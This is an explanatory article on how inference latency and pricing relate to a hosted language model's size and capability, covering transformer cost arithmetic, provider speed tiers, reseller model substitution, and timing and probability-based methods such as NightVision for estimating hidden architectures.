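# Inference cost and latency as evidence of a language model's size and capability, and the effect of layer padding

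## What is claimed about a hosted model, and how it computes an answer

A hosted language model is a text-generating AI system that runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet. A customer sees the model's name, its price (usually in dollars per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write), and the text it returns, and can time how long that text takes to arrive. The weights, the learned numbers used to compute an answer, stay on the server. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors also typically observe only a fixed interface, with no control over how the service samples its text and no access to its internal logs.

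A large model needs more memory and more arithmetic per token than a small one of the same design. Outsiders therefore often infer that a slow or expensive service runs a large model, and that a large model is capable. Either inference can be wrong. For example, an engineer can add layers that change none of a model's answers (layer padding), which makes the model larger but no more capable.

### Identity, size and capability

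A provider may make three claims about what it sells, and each needs its own evidence.

- Identity: this is model X. The claimed model is the one that the provider names, the served model is the one that in fact computes the answers, and the identity claim is that they are the same.
- Size: the model has N parameters, meaning N learned values in its weights.
- Capability: the model can do Y, for example solve a given share of a set of mathematics problems.

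The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* contains all three, giving the model's name, its size (8 billion parameters) and a long list of scores. The version trained to follow instructions scores 69.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and 51.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model dates from July 2024 and is far behind today's best systems, but it is a convenient running example because anyone can download its weights.

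Buyers tend to take the claims about a model's identity, size and capability together, though some can be false while others are true. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes customers who choose a service by its advertised parameter count or benchmark results, and lists what a provider might run instead without telling them. If the provider runs a fine-tuned variant (the same model after some further training), the identity claim is false but the size claim is still true. A quantised version, which stores the same weights at lower precision, also keeps the parameter count and most of the ability. If an 8-billion-parameter model is sold as the 70-billion version, the identity and size claims are both false, though a customer with easy questions may never notice a loss of capability.

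Size and capability are even more loosely related, because training can change a model's capability without changing its size. Meta's card also has a column for Llama 3 8B, released three months earlier with the same layer shapes. Its instruction-following version scored 29.1% on MATH, while the newer one scored 51.9%. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that depth, width and parameter count together determine a model's running cost, memory footprint and capability, which is too strong for capability. Capability scores also depend on the test procedure. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the card gives the newer model 30.4%, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives it 32.8% in a test where the model first wrote out its reasoning.

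### Who checks these claims

Customers have the most obvious reason to check which model is answering. Many buy through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to somebody else's model. *KBF* (2026) points out that the relay alone decides which model receives each request, and that it can profit from the price gap between flagship and budget models by choosing the cheaper one. A provider can also send just a tenth of the traffic to a cheaper model while billing every request as the advertised one, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response would reveal this. Not every substitution is fraudulent. Cai and colleagues mention providers who reroute requests because the advertised model is overloaded.

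Researchers check which model a service is running because they report their results under that model's name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 unofficial resellers through the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. They then tested three in depth. On MedQA, a medical exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of 24 reseller endpoints (each the address for accessing one model), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of candidate models.

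Those numbers are stronger evidence about a model's capability than about its identity. According to Zhang and colleagues, a collapse in accuracy proves that the reseller does not reproduce the official model, but the cause could be either another model or an unstable service. They treat even a fingerprint match as support rather than proof, and they do not extend the result to the 14 resellers they did not test.

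Regulators mostly ask about size and capability. *Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on the model. Many open-source releases are exempt, and ordinary customers have no right to see the documentation. It must include the model's architecture and number of parameters. Both the Commission's *Annex XII*, which lists what downstream firms receive, and *Annex XI*, which lists what the Commission's enforcement body, the AI Office, can see, include this requirement. The copy of *Annex XI* used here comes from Prighter, a legal-services company. The official form, in a copy from IBF Solutions, requires the total parameter count to at least two significant figures.

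The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights and to the machines that host it, and to set minimum latency and throughput for its own evaluations.

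Everyone else depends on what companies choose to publish, and many publish nothing about size. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. Asking the model doesn't help much either. When Cai and colleagues directly asked several open models about their parameter count and precision, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded, and the models often refused or made up a number.

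### How a transformer computes the next token

The customer is left with the text and the response time as evidence, and interpreting the response time requires knowing what the server does during that time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers that repeatedly revise a list of numbers.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The server then looks up each token's row in the model's input table, which has one row for every vocabulary entry. That row is the token's hidden vector. Its length, the hidden dimension *d*, is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and stays the same through every layer.

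Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. If *h* is the vector that enters, a layer in the Llama family computes

*h′* = *h* + Attention(Norm(*h*))

*h″* = *h′* + FeedForward(Norm(*h′*))

and *h″* goes on to the next layer. Engineers call this addition of result to input the residual form. If both added terms are zero for every input, the layer passes on exactly what it received, and it is then an identity layer, the material of padding.

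Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer multiplies the normalised vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. A fourth matrix turns that average into an update of length *d*. Llama 3.1 8B does this in 32 parallel "heads" of 128 numbers each. To save memory, each group of four heads shares keys and values, so a layer has only 8 sets of them.

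The feed-forward part works on each token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, two matrices each expand the token's 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The layer applies a smooth function to one result, multiplies it entry by entry with the other, and uses a third matrix to shrink the product back to 4,096. Normalisation (Norm above) rescales a vector to a standard magnitude before each part, because otherwise the numbers could grow too large as each layer adds to them.

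After the last layer and a final normalisation, the server multiplies the resulting vector **h** by the output matrix **W**. Ellis and colleagues write this step as **z** = **Wh**, where **z** holds one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores to probabilities. The server uses these probabilities to pick a token, which the customer sees as a fragment of a word.

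### Counting the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B

Almost all of a model's parameters sit in these matrices, so anyone with the dimensions can work out its size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* supplies most of them: 32 layers, hidden dimension 4,096, feed-forward width 14,336, 32 attention heads, and 8 sets of keys and values. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) prints the three feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B and confirms that they carry no extra bias terms. Meta's paper rounds the vocabulary to 128,000, and the exact figure, 128,256, appears among the settings in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), which also show that the model keeps separate input and output tables. (Some smaller models use one table for both jobs.)

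| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output matrices | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 |
| Attention: key and value matrices | 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| Feed-forward: three matrices | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176,160,768 |
| One layer | 13 × 4,096² | 218,103,808 |
| All layers | 32 × 218,103,808 | 6,979,321,856 |
| Input and output tables | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 |
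| Total | | 8,029,995,008 |

The 13 is the sum of 2 for the query and output matrices, 0.5 for the key and value matrices, and 10.5 for the feed-forward matrices, all in units of 4,096² parameters. The key and value matrices are smaller because each produces eight sets of 128 numbers, or 1,024, which is a quarter of 4,096. Normalisation adds only 266,240 parameters across the whole model. The model has about 8.0 billion parameters in total, which agrees with its name.

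One layer has about 218 million parameters, or 2.7% of the model, and the feed-forward matrices across all layers make up 70% of the model's parameters. The EU form's requirement of two significant figures is fairly strict for a model this small, because "8.0 billion" allows an error of 50 million, less than a quarter of a layer.

### Total and active parameters

Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model: every token passes through every matrix in every layer. Meta chose this design for training stability, according to its paper. Many other models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer has several parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through only the few with the highest scores. The total parameter count covers all the experts, while the active count covers only what one token uses. If each layer of Llama 3.1 8B had eight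 feed-forward blocks of the present size and the router chose two, the model would have about 47.5 billion parameters in total and about 13.7 billion active. The difference matters to a buyer who times the model's responses, because the server has to hold all 47.5 billion in memory but computes with only 13.7 billion for any one token. A seller could honestly advertise either number, so a size claim is incomplete unless it specifies which count it uses.

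### Prefill, decode and the two delays

A server handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it runs all the prompt's tokens through each layer together, since they are all available from the start, and then picks the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires a full pass through the layers, and the server can't start on the next token until that pass is finished, because the next token depends on the new one. In both phases the layers run in order, since each needs the output of the one below.

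The server stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache, because recomputing them at every decode step would waste a lot of computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token (32 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers, once for keys and once for values), or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A conversation that fills the model's full context of roughly 131,000 tokens needs about 17 gigabytes of cache, slightly more than the weights take up at the same precision.

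A user with a stopwatch can time both phases, roughly. Time to first token is the wait between sending the prompt and seeing the answer begin, and on a long prompt prefill dominates it, although the network and any queue at the server add their share. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that, and it depends mainly on decode. For an answer of *n* tokens,

total time ≈ time to first token + (*n* − 1) × time per output token.

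The separation is less clear for models that write hidden reasoning before they reply, because the wait for the first visible word includes the time spent decoding that reasoning, perhaps thousands of tokens.

Neither delay comes with a description of the hardware that produced it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives developers credit for disclosing how much computation and time a clearly specified task takes on clearly specified hardware. The six companies that published nothing about model size got no credit for this either, so their customers can time a response but have no official figure to compare it with.

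## How size and depth affect speed and cost

Anyone who knows a model's dimensions can calculate the maximum speed at which a given machine could run it. The calculation uses the amount of arithmetic per token and the amount of data the chip has to fetch from memory. When several chips share the work, it also includes the time they spend exchanging results.

### Arithmetic per token

Almost all of a transformer's arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. For each token, every number in a matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so

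operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

The input table in Llama 3.1 8B requires a lookup but no arithmetic. The remaining 7.50 billion of its 8.03 billion parameters require about 15.0 billion operations per token. The rule gives about 26 billion operations for the mixture of experts described above, which has 47.5 billion parameters in total and 13.7 billion active. A dense model of the same total size would need 94 billion.

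The rule leaves out the step in which attention compares a token with all the earlier ones. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) counts 4 × layers × heads × head dimension operations in this step for each token of context. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 524,000 operations, which adds 3.5% to the total with 1,000 tokens of context and doubles the total at about 28,600 tokens.

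### Why prefill and decode have different bottlenecks

Nvidia's H100 is a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so it can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Decoding for a single user needs only about one operation per byte, since each weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations. Prefill uses each weight once for every token of the prompt, so it performs far more operations per byte read.

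To process a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the layers of Llama 3.1 8B need about 14 trillion operations, which take 14 milliseconds at the chip's full speed. Reading the weights takes less than 5 milliseconds and can happen at the same time, so the arithmetic determines the processing time.

In decode, the GPU has to read the weights again for every new token, because its fast on-chip cache holds only about 50 megabytes. At 16-bit precision the 7.50 billion weights take up 15.0 gigabytes, and

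15.0 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 4.5 milliseconds per token,

which is at most 223 tokens per second. The arithmetic for that token would take 0.015 milliseconds.

The 4.5 milliseconds is the minimum for one user on one such GPU, at this precision and with one pass through the model per token. Real services are slower. Erdil assumes that a GPU sustains at most 75% of its rated bandwidth, which would raise the figure to 6.0 milliseconds. The GPU also has to read the key-value cache, which adds 5.1 milliseconds for a conversation that fills the model's whole context. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same division to a 70-billion-parameter model, whose 16-bit weights take 140 gigabytes. Even the chips with the fastest memory of this type can't give one user more than a few tens of tokens per second.

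Newer chips have made this imbalance worse. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They add that providers often run prefill and decode on different servers. A user who measures both delays may therefore be timing two different machines.

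### Several chips, and why depth costs more than width

Providers usually split a model across several GPUs, each of which holds a slice of every matrix. The GPUs can then read their slices in parallel, but they have to combine their partial results before the next matrix multiplication can begin. Erdil's simplest model of this has two terms:

time per token = *L* × 4 × 2 µs × (√*G* − 1) + *W* ÷ (*G* × *B*)

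Here *L* is the number of layers, *G* the number of GPUs, *W* the size of the weights in bytes and *B* the memory bandwidth of one GPU. The second term is the time to read the weights, divided among the GPUs. The first term is the communication time. Each layer has four matrix multiplications that must run one after another, each followed by an exchange among about √*G* GPUs in a ring. The results travel around the ring twice, taking about one microsecond (µs) per hop.

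Adding GPUs shortens the time spent reading from memory but lengthens the time spent exchanging data between GPUs, so speed peaks at a certain number of GPUs. For Llama 3 8B, Erdil calculates that the peak is 966 tokens per second with 11 GPUs, or 1.04 milliseconds per token, of which communication takes about 0.6 milliseconds. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips in 2024 reached about 400 tokens per second. Part of the gap arises because the calculation underestimates how long the exchanges take. Erdil's more detailed version gives each exchange a fixed delay of at least 6.8 microseconds, so the 128 exchanges per token take at least 0.87 milliseconds.

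For large models, the shortest possible time per token is approximately

3 × (*L* × 4 × 1 µs)^(2/3) × (*W* ÷ *B*)^(1/3).

The weights *W* grow in proportion to *L* × *d*², where *d* is the hidden dimension. Substituting this gives *L*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3) × *d*^(2/3), so the minimum time grows as *L* × *d*^(2/3).

Doubling a model's parameter count by doubling the number of layers doubles the minimum time per token, while doing it by making each layer 41% wider raises that time by only 26%. Each extra layer adds four exchanges between GPUs, which must happen one after another. A wider layer still has four exchanges and only adds data to read, which the GPUs share. A single GPU has no exchanges, so adding layers and widening them have nearly the same effect on the minimum time.

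Designers usually increase depth and width together. In one family of dense models, the number of layers grew roughly as the fourth root of the parameter count *N*. The minimum time per token then grows as *N*^(1/6) × *N*^(1/3), which is the square root of *N*. By this rule, a model with four times the parameters takes twice as long per token.

Erdil checks the rule against measurements that Google researchers published in 2022 for three sizes of the PaLM model, running on Google's own chips.

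| Model | Measured time per token | Square-root rule, starting from PaLM 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| PaLM 62B | 13 ms | 11 ms |
| PaLM 540B | 32 ms | 33 ms |

The agreement is good, but the three models share one design, and the same team tuned each one for speed. Erdil also starts from Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens per second and predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, both consistent with the leading providers of 2024. That match is partly luck, because the simple rule leaves out speculative decoding, a shortcut that Erdil's more detailed model must include to reach the best provider's combination of speed and price for the 70-billion model. Erdil warns against overstating the agreement, since the neglected factors seem roughly to cancel out.

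The rule also describes the fastest possible service, but a provider can choose a slower and cheaper one. In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia built a similar model of inference time. It takes the longer of reading time and arithmetic time, then adds a synchronisation delay for every layer. For chips resembling Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, they calculated that Llama 3 70B would reach 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, and that Llama 3 405B, almost six times as large, would reach 776 on 128 chips.

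### What changes the speed of the same model

On a single GPU, doubling memory bandwidth halves the decode time per token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives a bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's older A100, at which Llama 3.1 8B needs at least 7.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 4.5 on the H100. Ma and Patterson list eight memory stacks of up to 2,048 gigabytes per second each for the new Rubin generation, which would reduce the minimum to about 0.9 milliseconds. The gain is much smaller in a large cluster, because faster memory doesn't speed up the exchanges between GPUs. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth there cuts the time per token by 20% at most.

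Increasing the batch size, the number of requests that a server decodes together, lowers the cost per token but slows each user's output. The GPU reads the weights once per step for the whole batch, so extra users add little delay at first, although each has a separate key-value cache that the GPU must also read. For Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, a step takes at least 7.0 milliseconds with 64 users who each have 1,000 tokens of context, compared with 4.5 for a single user, but it produces 64 tokens instead of one. If the contexts are so short that reading the caches takes almost no time, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck beyond about 300 users, and further requests lengthen every step without making tokens cheaper. With 1,000 tokens of context each, reading stays the bottleneck at any batch size, because every extra user adds about 0.039 milliseconds of cache reading but only about 0.016 milliseconds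 of arithmetic.

A mixture of experts loses some of its speed advantage in a large batch. In the example with eight experts and two used per token, a single request reads a quarter of the feed-forward weights. A batch of eight requests reads about 90% of them on average, if the router spreads tokens evenly and independently. The active parameter count still determines the amount of arithmetic per token, but on a busy server the time spent reading weights depends on a number close to the total parameter count.

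Lower numerical precision reduces the number of bytes to read. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 8 bits instead of 16 would cut the single-GPU floor to about 2.2 milliseconds. On a cluster the effect is again weaker: for Llama 3 70B, Erdil's detailed model gives 83 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit, in each case using the setup that offers customers the best combination of speed and price. (Strictly speaking, the weights are then no longer quite the same, since the provider has rounded them.)

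Speculative decoding avoids the need for a full pass of the large model for each token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first rejection. The acceptance rule uses both models' probabilities to ensure that the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's output alone. Erdil calculates that speculative decoding raises the efficient speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second if each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance. Acceptance rates in the Llama family ranged from about 70% to 90% depending on the models and the prompts, so the choice of prompt can also affect the speed.

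Prompt caching and queueing both affect the time to first token, but they have little to do with the model's size. The main effect of caching is to shorten this delay. If many requests begin with the same long document or instructions, the server can store the keys and values for that part and skip most of the prefill. Queueing lengthens the delay because a request may have to wait for room on a busy server.

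*Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2023) timed ten models through their providers' services in 2022. The researchers then estimated how fast each would run on the same software and the same type of GPU. They used copies of the models with random weights, since the weights' values don't affect running time.

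OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter davinci offered one of the best combinations of speed and accuracy on all four test tasks when speed was based on measured response times. It lost that position when the models were compared on the same hardware and software, so its advantage came from how OpenAI served it. Heavy load made some services up to twice as slow. AI21's 17-billion-parameter model often took longer to answer than the company's 178-billion-parameter model because the smaller model's response times varied more.

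### One model at several speeds

Providers now sell such differences openly. Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, *Pricing*, and OpenAI's for its GPT models, *Flagship models*, showed the following in November 2026. Prices are in dollars per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

| Service | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Advertised speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 | answers arrive later |
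| Standard | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | baseline |
| Fast | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | up to 2.5 times standard |
| Ultrafast | – | $24 / $120 | no figure for this model |

Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*, describes the fast service as the same model, equally capable, in a faster configuration. The service generates output tokens faster but isn't meant to shorten the time to first token. Anthropic doesn't explain the configuration. Smaller batches, more chips per copy of the model and more speculative decoding would all fit the description, and the first two would also explain a higher price.

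OpenAI's fastest service uses different hardware from its standard service. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, on chips from Cerebras, known for processors the size of an entire silicon wafer (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026).

These differences are large enough to make a naive estimate of size badly wrong. An observer who applied the square-root rule would conclude from a 2.5-fold speed-up that the model was about 6 times smaller, and from a 14-fold speed-up that it was about 200 times smaller.

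Speed is also weak evidence of which of a company's models is answering. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 70 for the cheaper Terra, and more than 100 for Luna, the cheapest. Sol costs almost 17 times as much as Luna per output token, yet its guaranteed speed is only 20% lower, and Terra's is lower than Sol's. These are minimums, so actual speeds may differ more.

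### Cost and price

The cost of a token to the provider is mostly the cost of occupying the hardware:

cost per token = number of GPUs × rental price per second × time per step ÷ batch size.

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil assumes, Llama 3.1 8B costs at least $2.49 per million output tokens for a single user. With the batch of 64 described earlier, it costs about $0.06. The model, chip and rental price are the same in both cases, so utilisation alone changes the cost by a factor of about 40. Hours in which the GPU sits idle raise the average cost further. High utilisation also makes batch services cheap. When nobody is waiting for an answer, the provider can collect requests and run them in much larger batches, according to Finn's *Inference Arithmetic*, which was written for a company that sells such a service.

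The price a customer pays includes a margin that outsiders can't see. Margins on openly available models can be thin, because any company with GPUs can offer the same model. Erdil estimated that providers of Llama 3 8B and 70B in 2024 charged less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs. Narayanan and colleagues estimated running costs up to ten times lower than the prices charged for the models of 2022, many of which were available from only one company. Their estimates exclude the cost of training, which a developer presumably also has to recover from its customers.

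Some price differences reflect the hardware. Both Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for output as for input in the table above, and Erdil estimates that short-context decode uses a GPU's arithmetic three to five times less efficiently than prefill. But providers sometimes deliberately charge the same rate for requests that cost different amounts to serve. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same price per token for a 9,000-token prompt as for a 900,000-token one, although a longer context requires more attention arithmetic and has more cache to read. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that cache reads alone cost about $6 per million output tokens at a context of 100,000 tokens.

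A company can also sell below cost to win customers, or discount a model for a while. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a promotional price until 30 November 2026, though that price isn't necessarily below cost. When Anthropic first offered fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, it charged six times the standard price for a 2.5-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 5.5 it charges twice the standard price for the same advertised speed-up. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run the service or accepted a smaller margin, and the prices don't show which. OpenAI's Ultrafast price for GPT-6.2 Astra will instead double on 1 March 2027, from three to six times the standard rate.

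## Estimating a hidden model's size from its speed and price

To estimate a hidden model's size, an outsider has to run these calculations backwards, from a measured time or a published price to a number of layers or parameters. A single measurement depends on several unknowns, such as depth, width and hardware speed, so every method needs further measurements or assumptions to separate them.

### Early work on image networks

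Researchers estimated the size of image classifiers from their speed before commercial chatbots existed. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) timed 100 networks of different depths and layer sizes on a server processor, then fitted statistical models to predict the number of layers from the running time. The best model had a mean squared error of 3.8, so it was typically wrong by about two layers. For three target networks with 9, 11 and 13 layers, it predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8. Duddu and colleagues rounded every prediction up, which gave the right answer each time, but rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10 for the 11-layer network.

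The attacker needs the same type of processor as the target, and even then networks of different depths can take the same time. In the sample data, 16-layer networks took between 0.50 and 0.86 seconds, depending on layer size, and 19-layer networks took between 0.55 and 1.11 seconds.

Knowing the depth doesn't determine the size either. Duddu and colleagues used the inferred depth in an automated search for a substitute network that behaves like the target. For the first target, which has 309,290 parameters and 88.0% accuracy, the search found a network of the same depth with 535,114 parameters and 86.1% accuracy. For the third target, the substitute was one-third smaller.

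### NightVision: hidden dimension from probabilities

Ellis and colleagues developed NightVision, the most complete attack for estimating a language model's size. It estimates the hidden dimension first, then the depth, and finally the parameter count.

The first stage uses the last step of the model's computation, **z** = **Wh**, which turns a hidden vector **h** of length *d* into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose an observer collects these scores in a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. Every row comes from multiplying the same matrix **W** by a hidden vector, so at most *d* rows can be linearly independent, and any other row is a weighted sum of those. The number of independent rows is the table's rank, and if the table is large enough, the rank equals the hidden dimension *d*.

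Services that reveal such information return log-probabilities instead of scores. A log-probability is the score minus a constant shared by all tokens under a given prompt, and subtracting this constant raises the rank by at most one.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used the same fact to find the hidden dimensions of commercial models. They worked out the scores for the whole vocabulary using logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise or lower the score of a chosen token. Providers then removed or restricted the setting. According to Ellis and colleagues, most now reveal only the log-probability of the token the model picks.

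NightVision therefore has to wait until the model samples each token. It sends 20,000 prompts of five random characters each, drawn from groups such as emoji, Braille and Arabic letters. Such strings are probably absent from the model's training data, so the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A high temperature setting spreads it further. The attack samples each prompt up to a million times, then drops prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared at least once under every remaining prompt. At least *d* prompts and *d* tokens must remain.

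In practice, servers compute with about three decimal digits of precision, and the rounding errors obscure the rank by making all the rows look slightly independent. Ellis and colleagues therefore calculate how much each independent direction contributes to the table and look for the point where the contributions become too small to distinguish from rounding error. In Carlini's more complete data, the contributions drop sharply at *d*. In NightVision's data they decline gradually, so the program picks the sharpest bend within a certain range and rounds up to a multiple of 128.

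On 32 open models, the average error in the hidden dimension was 23%. The estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. Results varied widely even between two models with the same true value of 4,096. For OLMo-3 7B, the program searched between 3,585 and 4,730, and its estimate was almost exactly right. For Llama 3.1 8B, it searched between 1,655 and 3,077, so even the top of the range was 25% too low. Ellis and colleagues attribute this to too few samples, although they had already used the maximum of a million per prompt.

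That maximum amounts to 20 billion requests and about 800 billion tokens. The median number of tokens per target was around 400 billion, which would cost $1.6 million at $4 per million tokens, the standard input price of Claude Opus 5.5. Carlini's attack needed 12 to 190 times fewer tokens for the same accuracy.

### NightVision: depth from the time to read a long prompt

The second stage costs far less, about 10 million tokens. It models the response time *T* as

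*T* ≈ *β* × *L* × *ℓ*² × *d* + *α*

where *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* the length of the prompt in tokens and *d* the hidden dimension. The slope *β* stands for the speed of the hardware and software, and the offset *α* for delays that don't depend on the prompt. Ellis and colleagues estimate both from models whose dimensions they know. They then time the target, insert its estimated hidden dimension and solve for *L*.

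The *ℓ*² term comes from attention. Doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens but only doubles the work in the weight matrices, so a prompt has to be long before the *ℓ*² term dominates. Each request is limited to one output token because every additional token would add a decode step, which follows a different formula.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's formulas give test prompt lengths of about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Ellis and colleagues sent 100 requests at each length, one at a time, to a model on a single GPU. They discarded the extreme times and subtracted the time for a one-token prompt. Even at these lengths the equation is approximate, because it has no separate term for arithmetic outside attention. By the operation counts in the previous section, attention accounts for only about 38% of Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic on a 32,000-token prompt.

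The final step uses the same calculation that gave 8.0 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 8B. By default, NightVision assumes that the hidden model has Llama's proportions, which gives each layer 13 × *d*² parameters, and then adds the parameters in the input and output tables.

An error in the estimated hidden dimension causes errors in both the layer count and the parameter count. Timing determines only the product of layer count and hidden dimension, *L* × *d*, which is 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the first stage returned a hidden dimension of 3,072 instead of 4,096, even perfect timing would give 43 layers instead of 32, and the estimated parameter count would be 6.0 billion, 25% too low.

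### How accurate the estimates were

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 53% for both depth and parameter count, assuming the observer already knows the true hidden dimension. When Ellis and colleagues instead used their own estimates of the hidden dimension, on a somewhat different selection of models, the average errors were about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

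Some estimates were much better. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the depth was off by 16% and the parameter count by 14%. For models below 3 billion parameters, the estimates were often more than twice the true value, probably because attention doesn't dominate the running time of such small models. Estimates for two of IBM's Granite models were also poor because these models accept at most 4,096 tokens, too few for the *ℓ*² term to show.

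The average error of 53% is not very informative, because most of the larger test models were of similar size. Of the 19 test models with at least 3 billion parameters, 17 have between 3.1 and 8.2 billion. Guessing 5 billion for all 19 would give an average error of about 43%. That guess requires knowing the range in advance, and NightVision might do better than guessing on a more varied set. But the experiment is weak evidence that NightVision could distinguish a 30-billion-parameter model from a 300-billion-parameter one, which is the sort of distinction customers want to make.

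The assumed proportions are also wrong for many current designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts with 30.5 billion total parameters and 3.4 billion active ones. With its true depth and hidden dimension, the default formula gives 3.2 billion. Ellis and colleagues could avoid some of this error in their tests by looking up a model's real proportions when these were available, which isn't possible for someone investigating a secret model.

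The Qwen 3.5 family needed a different slope from the other models. Most of its layers use linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square. Only one layer in four uses ordinary attention, so applying the other models' slope to the 32-layer Qwen 3.5 9B would give an estimate of about 8 layers. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the model's family first, which requires examining its answers as well as its response times.

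They did test a change of hardware, estimating the relative speed of two types of Nvidia GPU, the H200 and the A100, by timing groups of models on each. The errors stayed at around 50%. This conversion works if the groups have similar average depths, which is hard to check when a company serves only its own secret models. They didn't test the method on servers that handle many requests together or split a model across GPUs, and they list varied serving environments as an open problem.

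### Long prompts on commercial services

Epoch AI has since measured how the time to first token grows with prompt length on commercial services. The researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two OpenAI and two Anthropic models and fitted

*T* = *α* + *βx* + *γx*²

where *x* is the prompt length in millions of tokens. In NightVision's equation, *γ* would be proportional to depth times hidden dimension.

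| Model | Estimated *γ* (seconds) | 95% interval from a second fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

The two OpenAI models behave roughly as NightVision's equation requires. Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't, since its response time grows almost linearly. Solving the equation for the model's depth would give a number close to zero. The Opus measurements are too noisy to be useful. Epoch AI concludes that full attention contributes much less to long-prompt processing in the Claude models, which would make them unsuitable for this method whatever their size.

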